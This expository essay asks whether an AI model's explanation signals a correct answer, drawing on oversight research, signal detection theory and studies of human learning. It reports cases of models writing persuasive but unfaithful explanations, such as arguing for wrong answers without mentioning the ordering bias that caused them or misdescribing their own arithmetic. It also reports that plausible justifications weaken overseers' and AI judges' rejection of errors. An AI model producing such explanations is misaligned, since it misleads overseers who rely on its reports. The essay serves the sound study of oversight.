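# When Does the Quality of an AI Model's Explanation Predict That Its Answer Is Correct?

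## How overseers use a model's explanation to judge its answer

An overseer is a person or an AI system that decides whether a language model's answers are right, in order to train the model, evaluate it, or act on what it has produced. Models answer questions in mathematics, medicine, law and programming, and overseers often cannot check the answers directly. So they read the explanation that came with an answer and, if it is good, infer that the answer is right too. People routinely make the same inference about one another, but it is less clear that it works for language models.

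### Who the overseers are

The most familiar overseers are paid raters. A developer shows them a model's outputs, often in pairs, asks which they prefer, and then trains the model to produce more outputs like those. For specialised work, developers hire experts such as doctors or programmers. People also use their judgement before and after this rating step. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues trace human judgement from curating training data to auditing AI systems and supervising them while they carry out tasks.

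People cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers also build automated overseers. A reward model is a neural network that learns from raters' past verdicts to predict the score they would give a new output. An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output according to instructions. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) reproduces one set of instructions, in which the judge must score a reply to the question "Which is greater, 9.11 or 9.9" on a scale from 1 to 5. The reply includes both working and an answer, but the judge gives them a single score because each level of the scale describes the response as a whole.

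Scientific American reported in 2026 that companies and academics also use language models to check another model's work in research mathematics and push it to try again. Mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told the magazine that such groups of models had sometimes run up almost $1,000 in charges and still reached the wrong answer.

Automated verdicts still have the weaknesses of the human judgement behind them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that reward models and preference data are stand-ins for what people want and can fail to capture it. If raters give high marks to convincing explanations of wrong answers, a reward model that accurately predicts their ratings will too.

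### Why overseers turn to explanations

Much of the work that people now give to models is hard to check. For example, *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that on tasks that are hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness".

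When overseers cannot check a model's answer, its explanation seems to give them another way to judge it. They may still be able to tell whether the explanation uses the relevant concepts, follows a recognised method and is coherent. Reading an explanation is also quicker than redoing the work, which matters to raters with many answers to judge, even when they could do the task themselves.

### Four kinds of explanation

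An explanation is any text offered in support of an answer. Overseers meet four kinds, which look alike on the page but come about in different ways. The examples below all concern one small question: which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9? (It is 9.9, which equals 9.90.)

| Kind | What it is | How it might read |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of method | A description of how to solve problems of this type | "Line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right." |
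| Reasoning trace, or chain of thought | The text a model writes before its answer | "Both have a 9 in front. 9.9 is 9.90. In the tenths, 9 beats 1. So 9.9." |
| Summary of a trace | A shorter account of the reasoning trace | "Compared the two decimals by their tenths." |
| Post-hoc justification | An explanation written after the answer is fixed, to support it | "It is 9.9, because 9.11 has only one tenth." |

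One reply can contain more than one kind of explanation. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reproduces the output of a small DeepSeek model asked to compare 8.11 and 8.9. The model first reasons its way to 8.9 in a paragraph, then writes a tidy four-step "solution" for the answer it has already reached.

Most users of the leading commercial models never see a raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that any reasoning text users receive is a summary written by a different model, and that no setting returns the original. Many Anthropic models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers an optional summary, according to its *Reasoning models*. An overseer outside these companies therefore often has to judge a model's answer using a summary of its reasoning that a different model wrote.

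Unlike the other entries in the table, a statement of method need not mention the numbers in the question. Articulation means stating a concept, rule or method in words, and execution means applying it to a particular case. A statement of method shows only articulation, so an overseer who takes it as a sign that the answer is right is assuming that a model that can state the method will also apply it correctly.

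### A correct method and a wrong answer

The quality of a model's explanation sometimes does not predict whether its answer is correct. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked two models whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both answered that 9.11 was larger. Zhang then asked each model how to compare decimals in general, and both gave a textbook procedure, beginning "Write the numbers one above the other, aligning the decimal points". Claude Sonnet 4 used the same two numbers as its example and compared them correctly.

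Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 "since 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place". Comparing 90 with 11 is the right method, but it shows that 9.9 is larger. Zhang attributes such failures to how these models learn and store procedures, but this exchange alone is not enough evidence to establish that theory.

The case shows that a model can state a method flawlessly and still give a wrong answer. It does not show how often this happens, and the wording of the question makes a difference. In July 2025, Liang asked several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, the plain question "which is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11", and all of them answered correctly (*9.9 vs 9.11*, a blog post for a model-testing tool, 2025). Several chatbots had got the question wrong a year earlier, but TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that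 ChatGPT and Kimi corrected themselves once users added that they meant numerical value.

Newer models no longer say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 all answered correctly in Opper's poll of models, *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, and *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found basic number comparison "effectively solved" for almost every model it tested. Smaller models still make mistakes when the notation is mixed. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026), several open-source ones were only 50–70% accurate on pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The decimals are still a useful example because any reader can check the answer, which an overseer of harder work cannot do.

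### Correctness, plausibility, faithfulness and verifiability

People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of four things. One of them, correctness, is a property of the answer. For example, 9.9 is the correct answer when a model is asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. The other three are properties of the explanation.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation reads, whether or not its claims are true. It depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

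Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the result. One of their tests is to replace a step with its negation. If the answer stays the same, that step did not affect the answer. Researchers once tended to conflate plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for evaluating them separately and treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

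Verifiability is how far an explanation lets an overseer tell a correct answer from a wrong one, which researchers can measure by comparing overseers' accuracy with and without it. The companies' own documentation contains a good contrast. Anthropic's sample summary, for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, lists three divisions with their remainders, and a reader can check each in a few seconds. OpenAI's sample, for the capital of France, calls Paris a well-known fact and then turns to how much charm to put into the reply. Someone who did not know the capital of France would be no better placed after reading it. (The word has another use: the position paper *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) calls explanations "unverifiable" when nobody can confirm that they match the model's decision process. That is a worry about faithfulness.)

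Any of the four can occur without the others. For example, a correct answer can come with an explanation that has none of the other three. Barez and colleagues describe a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It calculates the third side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment and gets the correct total of 30. The written steps are visibly wrong and don't show how the model got its result. They would also mislead a checker, since anyone who followed them would get 33 and reject a correct answer.

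Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models gave explanations that were only plausible. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts whose example questions always had the correct option in the same position. This made the models more likely to choose that position on a new question, even when the answer there was wrong. The models then wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answer and never mentioned the ordering.

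An explanation can be faithful without being persuasive or verifiable. If a model is asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, picks 9.11 at random and explains, "I guessed," its account is accurate but persuades nobody and doesn't help a reader work out which number is larger. A real trace in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) comes close to this. A small Qwen model comparing the same numbers reasoned that 11 is greater than 8 and chose 9.11. That mistake leads directly to the answer, so the trace may well be faithful, though this can't be confirmed from the text alone. The trace is also partly verifiable, because a reader who remembers place value will find the error at once.

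An explanation is verifiable if it helps an overseer confirm a right answer or expose a wrong one, so it can be verifiable without having any of the other merits. In Zhang's exchange, Claude Sonnet 4 also offered the subtraction 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21. Adding 0.21 to 9.9 gives 10.11, not 9.11, so the subtraction is wrong and the answer is suspect. Nobody knows whether the subtraction played any part in producing the answer, but an overseer doesn't need to know that to make this check.

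An explanation can also be unfaithful but verifiable. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the right total partly through something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. Barez and colleagues report that it described carrying the one when asked how it got the answer. That description is unfaithful, but a reader can follow it to get 95 and confirm the answer. The unfaithfulness matters when an overseer is deciding whether to trust the model's next sum, because a method the model uses only partly or not at all is a poor guide to where the model will go wrong.

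### The inference in three premises

When an overseer moves from "this is a good explanation" to "this answer is right" without checking the answer, the argument needs three premises:

1. A good explanation shows that the model knows the method.
2. A model that knows the method carries it out correctly.
3. The overseer can tell a good explanation from one that only reads well.

Zhang endorses something like the first premise when he writes that observers reasonably credit a model with comprehension if it explains an algorithm flawlessly, "just as we assess human understanding through explanation ability". His decimal example is a counterexample to the second. The third is in doubt whenever the reader is more like the layperson with the medical diagnosis than the doctor. Explanations can be useful evidence even if the premises have exceptions, but each premise has to hold often enough on the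 tasks where overseers rely on it. Each is an empirical claim and is tested separately below.

An overseer who recomputes Anthropic's three divisions checks the work directly and doesn't need a view about what the model knows. The premises matter most when the explanation offers little to recompute, or when the overseer lacks the skill or time to check it.

The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open question how well raters can judge an answer from its explanation when the model is more expert than they are. Its research agenda for the Alignment Project, a research fund, covers cases where someone could in principle establish the quality of the model's work. The institute notes that non-experts can judge how far to trust a human expert's message from surface features such as its tone, confidence and crispness. It asks whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains, and suggests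 that tools for inspecting a model's internals might help to find them. It also asks whether raters do better when they can question the model, and which questions work best.

The cues people use to judge human experts may well work badly on AI models. A confident tone is informative only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Developers train models on what people like, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs even when these make them less sceptical. Training on such preferences rewards a model for sounding confident whether or not it is right. In their 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures now that the people giving it often cannot tell whether an output is correct.

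## When an explanation carries information about correctness

A confident tone suggests that an answer is right only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. The same test applies to any other feature an overseer might notice in an explanation, such as a recognised method, a list of intermediate results, or length. For any such feature E, P(E | correct) is the probability that the explanation of a correct answer has E, and P(E | wrong) is the probability that the explanation of a wrong answer has it. E carries information about correctness only if these probabilities differ.

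### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states a suitable method for 54 of the 60 correct answers and 30 of the 40 wrong ones. An overseer who knows only the model's record should give any answer a 60% chance of being right. If she then sees that an answer comes with a suitable method, it is one of 84 such answers, of which 54 are correct, so the chance rises to 64%.

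Bayes' rule gives the general calculation, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

P(correct | E) / P(wrong | E) = [P(E | correct) / P(E | wrong)] × [P(correct) / P(wrong)]

The odds after seeing E equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the fraction in the first square brackets, which is the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.8. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the explanation, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), among answers to the same question, those with shorter reasoning traces were generally more accurate, so a reader who took length as a sign of care would adjust the odds in the wrong direction.

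A missing feature is evidence too. In the example, 6 correct answers and 10 wrong ones lack a suitable method. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, which lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 38%. The overseer therefore learns much more from the absence of a suitable method than from its presence. This matters for models that write well about everything. If 95% of wrong answers come with a good explanation, the likelihood ratio of a good explanation cannot exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

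### The gain over judging the answer alone

An overseer usually has more to go on than the model's record. She has read the question and the answer, and she may already have a view. The explanation is worth only what it adds to that. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) puts this as a formula. Let R(V) be the payoff that a decision-maker can expect if she makes the best possible use of the information V. For someone who already has V₂, the gain from V₁ is

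R(V₁ and V₂ together) − R(V₂)

Here V₂ is the question and answer, and V₁ is the explanation. If the overseer has already added 36 and 59 herself, a correct explanation of carrying the one doesn't help her judge the answer, even if such explanations are much more common with right answers.

The formula assumes an ideal reader. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats this reader's performance as an upper limit for anyone with the same information. An ideal reader never does worse for receiving an explanation, because she can ignore it. Real overseers can do worse, so a study has to measure their performance without explanations, which is called the answer-only baseline. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge a model's answers to competition-level mathematics problems. The students were right 80.9% of the time with the model's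 justifications and 83.6% of the time without them. Nineteen students are too few to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

A comparison will overstate the value of an explanation if it gives the overseer less chance to think when she sees only the answer. Three AI judges in the same study went from 55% to about 85% accuracy when they received justifications, but they also reached 85% without justifications when they could reason before giving a verdict. The 55% is low partly because the researchers balanced the problems so that quick answer-only verdicts were wrong on half of them.

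### Easy questions and hard questions

A feature of an explanation can correlate with correctness across a whole test without helping to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. For example, models may write cleaner explanations for easy questions, which they also get right more often, and this alone would make explanation quality correlate with correctness across the test.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten get 0. The score represents the model's certainty, but a grade for explanation quality would behave the same way. The usual summary of such a score is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen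 wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into its parts:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between questions)

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. The twenty answers form 100 correct–wrong pairs, and 18 of them share a question, so λ is 0.18. The other 82% compare an answer to the easy question with an answer to the hard one. If a study collects one answer per question, λ is zero, and its pooled score includes no comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question.

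Bulut also shows how large the effect can be. He reconstructed a published result in which a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, predicted whether an answer would be right after the model had written only four tokens (words or parts of words). The probe scored 0.849 on pooled attempts and 0.496 within problems. Another predictor did not use the reasoning trace at all, only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. It scored 0.873 on 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1. These results show that a predictor can get a high pooled score with almost no information about which answers to the same problem are correct. They don't show how informative finished explanations are within a problem, because four tokens are too few to be an explanation.

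Pooling questions can hide a relationship as well as create one. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found no significant correlation for Claude 3.7 across a full set of science questions, but found one among those labelled "Hard Graduate".

Learning that a question is hard for a model helps someone decide whether to rely on its answer. But raters often produce training data by comparing two answers to the same question, and for that they need features that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question less well than it distinguished easy questions from hard ones, in all five models they tested and on all four of their measures of certainty.

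### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to accept

An overseer can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and an explanation may reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

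The hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts, and the false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. In the theory, each answer seems more or less right to her, and she accepts it if it seems right enough to pass a cutoff, called her criterion. Correct answers seem more right on average, but the impressions vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. Lowering the criterion raises both H and F. She can raise H and lower F at the same time only if the curves overlap less.

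Calculating the overlap takes a function called z, which turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives the point below which that percentage of the curve lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas:

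d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, pronounced "d-prime", is discriminability, the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is 0 for an overseer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The second is the decision criterion, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. It is 0 for an unbiased overseer and negative for one who leans towards accepting. Some authors use the opposite sign, so that a negative value means leaning towards rejecting.

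*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people taking a face-recognition test. One says yes to 84% of the faces he has seen before and 16% of the new ones. The other says yes to 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they distinguish old faces from new ones about equally well. The second person scores only 74% correct overall, compared with 84% for the first, because the second is much readier to say yes.

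### A worked example

Imagine an overseer who, without explanations, accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, her d′ is about 1.10 and her c is about −0.29. She then starts reading explanations, which make every answer, right or wrong, look a little better, so she accepts 90% of correct answers and about 57% of wrong ones. Her d′ is still about 1.10, but her c has fallen to about −0.73.

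If half the answers are correct, her accuracy falls from 70% to about 66%. Of the answers she accepts, 61% are now correct, down from 67%, while 81% of those she rejects are wrong, up from 75%. Her acceptance has become weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because the likelihood ratio H/F falls from 2 to about 1.6. The likelihood ratio for a wrong answer when she rejects it, (1 − F)/(1 − H), rises from 3 to about 4.3, so her rejection is stronger evidence than before.

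The same overseer might now review a stronger model that gets 95% of answers right, so that 950 of 1,000 answers are correct and 50 are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 760 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 79%. With explanations, she accepts 855 of the correct answers and about 29 of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 88%, still below the 95% she would score by accepting every answer unread. About 97% of the answers she accepts are still correct. These high percentages hide the fact that she now misses more than half of the errors and is no better than before at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

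Accepting answers more readily can be reasonable. She rejects 95 fewer correct answers and accepts about nine more wrong ones, which is an improvement if both errors matter equally. Accepting more readily does more harm than good once a false acceptance is more than about eleven times as damaging as a false rejection, as it might be with a drug dose or a change to a payment system.

### Three possible effects of an explanation

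Explanations can improve discrimination, shift the criterion, or do both. The table adds two invented cases to the example, with the same starting point.

| Overseer | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% are correct | Accuracy if 95% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 | 70% | 79% |
| Shifted criterion | 90% | 57% | 1.1 | −0.7 | 66% | 88% |
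| Better discrimination | 87% | 29% | 1.7 | −0.3 | 79% | 86% |
| Both | 94% | 46% | 1.7 | −0.7 | 74% | 92% |

Overall accuracy does not show whether an overseer has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones or merely more lenient. When 95% of answers are correct, the more lenient overseer scores higher than the more discerning one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that AI judges' average accuracy fell by under two percentage points while their rejection of wrong answers fell by more than twelve. The false-acceptance rate is not enough on its own either. In the last row of the table, explanations make the overseer more discerning, but she also accepts more wrong answers than she did without them.

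Asking overseers how much they trust the model is no better. Their trust may rise because the explanations help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or because the explanations make every answer more convincing. Ratings of helpfulness are also unreliable because overseers usually don't find out which of their verdicts were wrong. An overseer who accepts a wrong answer because of a persuasive explanation may well remember that explanation as helpful.

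### What a study has to report

To show that explanations are informative, a study needs verdicts on the same answers with and without explanations. No one should judge the same answer twice, because they may remember it. Zhu and colleagues showed no participant the same item in both conditions.

The study also needs plenty of wrong answers, and these are getting harder to find. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports how well models' stated probabilities separate their right answers from their wrong ones, but only where there are at least five of each. On one question set, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors to qualify. Researchers can write wrong answers themselves, as Cai and colleagues did for their easiest questions, but overseers may find these errors easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Small samples also produce rates of exactly 0% or 100%,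 for which z is infinite. A common correction is to count 25 acceptances out of 25 as 24.5, but Wixted advises fixing the experiment if this happens often.

The essential figures are H and F in each condition, the number of answers behind them, and the resulting d′ and c, all with margins of error. From these, a reader can calculate how likely a verdict is to be right at any base rate (the proportion of answers that are correct). Single-number summaries do not allow this, although some, such as Zhu and colleagues' balanced verifiability score, give right and wrong answers equal weight. Cai and colleagues show how two others can mislead. The first is the share of a judge's rejections that are correct. A judge that rejects only two answers, both wrong, gets a perfect score but misses almost every error. The second is the "flip rate", the share of a judge's correct rejections that explanations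 turn into acceptances. It is 50% whether a judge goes from 80 correct rejections to 40 or from 4 to 2.

Studies should state which answers each rate covers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, so its rates can't be compared with rates over all answers. Collecting several answers to each question, or at least measuring the question's difficulty, would show whether explanations distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

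Overseers should say how sure they are as well as whether they accept. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is independent of the criterion only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, and equal width is often doubtful. If the widths differ, a change in leniency can look like a change in discrimination. Researchers can detect this from graded ratings but not from yes-or-no verdicts. They can also use the ratings to calculate an AUROC for the overseer's own judgements, which does not depend on where she sets her criterion.

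## Stating a method and carrying it out in human learners

People learn from dealing with one another to judge someone's competence by their explanations. A teacher who hears a pupil explain clearly how to add fractions assumes that the pupil understands the method and will get the next sum right. Psychologists have tested both assumptions by measuring what people can say about a task separately from how well they do it.

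### Concepts, procedures and words

Researchers who study mathematics learning distinguish conceptual knowledge from procedural knowledge. In *Not a One-Way Street*, Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015) define conceptual knowledge as knowledge of abstract, general principles, and procedural knowledge as knowledge of series of steps that reach a goal. For example, a child has conceptual knowledge if they know that the two sides of an equation must have the same value, and procedural knowledge if they can fill in the blank in 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + _.

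Procedural knowledge is easier to measure than conceptual knowledge. Researchers set familiar problems and count how many a person solves. To measure conceptual knowledge, they use unfamiliar tasks, so that people have to work from the principle instead of following a procedure they already know. These tasks can include judging whether another child's method makes sense, comparing two quantities, defining a term or explaining an answer.

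Only some of those tasks require people to use words. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues point out that people can have conceptual knowledge they cannot verbalize. To measure verbalizable knowledge, which is whatever a person can put into words, researchers have asked people to describe freely how they did a task or to answer written questions about it. A stricter test is to give the description to a newcomer and see how well the newcomer does by following it. Stating a method depends on verbalizable knowledge and carrying it out depends on procedural knowledge, so the most relevant evidence comes from studies that measured both in the same people.

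### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, looked for cases where the two come apart. In one of their tasks, people managed a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the participant chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to bring output to a target and keep it there. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind the program:

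new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, each on a scale from 1 to 12. If the factory last produced 6,000 tons and the manager employs 800 workers, the new output is 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. If she keeps 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 10 = 6, so production returns to 6,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also randomly raised or lowered output by 1,000 tons, which made the pattern hard to spot.

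Afterwards, participants answered written questions about the factory. A typical question gave the current workforce, the current output and a new workforce, and participants had to predict the next output.

Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction about how the system worked helped them answer more questions correctly but not run the factory better. Talking aloud while doing the task, on its own, changed neither score. Combining instruction with talking aloud improved how well they ran the factory, so the participants seem to have needed both the principle and a reason to apply it to each decision.

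Practice made people skilled, but they could not explain their skill. This makes a poor explanation weaker evidence of poor work, but it is no reason to distrust a good one. Instruction is more troubling for anyone judging people by their explanations, because it taught people more about the system without improving their performance.

Part of that gap may arise because the questions asked participants to predict output from a workforce, whereas running the factory means choosing a workforce to get a desired output. Rearranging the rule gives a method for choosing the workforce, which is to take the number halfway between the last output and the target. Someone who has been told how the factory behaves, but not this method, still has to work it out each turn.

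In *Implicit learning*, a review of such experiments, Dienes and Berry (1997) report that Berry and Broadbent also asked participants to write down how they had tried to reach the target. Many left the question blank and protested that they could not put it into words. Others wrote only that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level.

The better managers even tended to do worse on the questions. According to Buchner and colleagues, nine of the ten correlations that Berry and Broadbent calculated between control and question scores were negative, with an average of −0.31, though only one was significantly below zero. Some psychologists concluded that people have two ways of learning, one deliberate and reportable and the other passive and hard to report, and that each interferes with the other.

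### Did the questions fit what people had learned?

Buchner and colleagues proposed a simpler reason for the negative correlations. The factory has 144 possible combinations of workforce and previous output. A good manager stays near the target and so sees few of them, while a bad manager moves further from it and sees many. The questions sampled the whole range, which favoured people who had seen more of it.

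They tested this with 38 students, who managed the factory for two blocks of 30 turns and then answered 12 questions. In the second block, students who hit the target more often had met fewer combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students got 56% of questions right when they had met the situation described and 39% right when they had not. The direct correlation between control and question scores was only −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

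A statistical procedure then sorted the students into two groups. The correlation was −0.73 among 28 students in the middle and +0.61 among the other ten, who had learned either very little or a great deal. The size of these correlations may be misleading because the procedure formed the groups from the same two scores that it then correlated. Buchner and colleagues treat the procedure mainly as a heuristic.

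A second experiment by Buchner and colleagues partly contradicted their account. Forty students who were given a new target in each block met more combinations than 41 students with a constant target, but they answered fewer questions correctly, about 8 out of 24 against nearly 10. Breadth of experience therefore can't be all that matters. Buchner and colleagues suggest that the students with changing targets met too many combinations to remember any of them well. Their account is still a plausible reason why good managers did poorly on the questions. It does not explain why instruction improved answers and left control unchanged, because Buchner and colleagues set aside the experiments in which Berry and Broadbent gave instruction.

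Other researchers asked questions closer to what managers do. In a 1989 experiment that Dienes and Berry describe, Marescaux and colleagues asked participants how many workers to employ in a given situation. Participants did well when the situation came from their own session and the target was the one they had practised with, but poorly when the researchers made the situation up. Dienes and Fahey found the same pattern in a 1995 experiment, with performance at chance on new situations. People seem to have built something like a look-up table that links particular situations to particular responses, in which case they had no general method to state.

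Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, concluded from such findings that there is little evidence for the strong split earlier researchers had inferred between having a skill and being able to describe it. Dienes and Berry agree that well-matched questions bring the knowledge out, but free explanations still convey less than people know. Stanley and colleagues (1989) had people write instructions for the task after every ten turns, then gave the instructions to newcomers. The instructions helped only if they were written about four blocks after the writers' own performance had improved. McGeorge and Burton (1989) turned people's stated rules into computer programs. Only about a third of the programs did at least as well as the person whose rules they used.

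People's ability to explain a task can therefore lag behind their ability to do it and later catch up. Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, ran four experiments on when the two abilities are associated and when they are not, using equations whose form people had to discover by trial and error. Buchner and colleagues cite Sanderson's work when describing how the association returns. Someone who learns quickly or practises long enough may work out a rule equivalent to the factory's equation, and can then calculate both the right workforce and the answer to any question about the system. People who have learned nothing fail at both tasks. The negative correlation appears between these stages, when people rely on remembered cases.

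The kind of task matters too. When Dienes and Fahey used a version of the task in which the relationship was easy to notice, people could handle situations they had not seen before. School mathematics is more like this version, because teachers state the general method and pupils set out to learn it.

### Teaching children to explain the equal sign

Many children in late primary school cannot solve 7 + 3 + 9 = 7 + _. They take the equal sign to mean "work out the total" and add up either all the numbers or those before the sign. Such problems are useful for research because a short lesson can change how children understand, solve and explain them.

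Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009, *In pursuit of knowledge*) gave 40 children a lesson of about six minutes. Nineteen learned what the equal sign means but no method for solving problems. The other 21 learned a method, which was to add the numbers on the left and then subtract the number on the right. All the children then solved six practice problems, heard whether they were right, and explained why another child's answer was correct and a different child's was wrong.

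Children who had the lesson on meaning gave a reason based on equality in 54% of their explanations, compared with 15% for children who had learned the method, who mostly recited its steps. Yet the groups did not differ reliably in how well they solved problems on later tests, whether the problems looked like the practice ones or had a new format. The difference in their explanations therefore did not correspond to a reliable difference in skill.

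The likely reason is that children could score well by repeating what the lesson had told them. The experimenter taught one group that an equal sign means its left and right sides match, and the researchers then counted an explanation as conceptual if it referred to making the two sides equal.

Within the groups, however, children who gave more conceptual explanations were better at learning the procedure and handling new formats, even after Matthews and Rittle-Johnson controlled for lesson type and prior knowledge. The frequency of these explanations accounted for about 19% of the remaining variation in procedural learning and 27% of that in transfer to new formats. Reciting the steps did not predict procedural learning. These estimates are rough because they come from only 40 children, but the contrast makes sense. Almost every child in the method group could use the taught steps during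 practice, so describing them did little to distinguish the children who would still be using them two weeks later.

Older research also links successful learning to explanations that give reasons. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson summarise a 1989 study in which Chi and colleagues watched students work through examples in a physics text. The best learners explained the examples to themselves without being asked, and justified each step. Later studies found that successful learners refer more often to principles and to the purpose of a step, and less often think they understand when they don't. Prompting all learners to explain is less dependable. It has improved learning in many subjects but not in others, and it had no effect in Matthews and Rittle-Johnson's second experiment, where all 48 children had the lesson on meaning.

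An earlier study with the same kind of problem shows how much the form of the question matters. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999), in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, first tested 86 children in fourth and fifth grade, of whom 27 solved at least one of two problems and 59 solved neither. The children then answered several questions about equality:

| What the child could do | Solved a problem (27 children) | Solved neither (59 children) | Likelihood ratio |
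|---|---|---|---|
| Say what "equal" means | 93% | 92% | 1.0 |
| Define the equal sign | 30% | 19% | 1.6 |
| Recognise correct uses of the equal sign in varied equations | 52% | 19% | 2.7 |

Nearly every child could say what "equal" means, so a good answer to that question did not indicate skill. A correct definition of the equal sign was weak evidence of skill, and the difference between the groups was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The strongest evidence came from the task that required no explanation. The table also shows that a missing explanation can be weak evidence of a lack of skill, since 70% of the children who solved a problem could not define the equal sign.

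Rittle-Johnson and Alibali then gave some of the children who had solved neither problem a brief lesson on either the principle or a method. After the lesson, most children in both groups solved the standard problems. On ten problems with a changed format, such as a blank on the left or multiplication instead of addition, children taught the principle solved an average of 5.9, and children taught the method solved an average of 1.7. The children taught the method mostly went back to the mistakes they had made before the lesson or picked up other common ones, and they rarely misapplied the new method.

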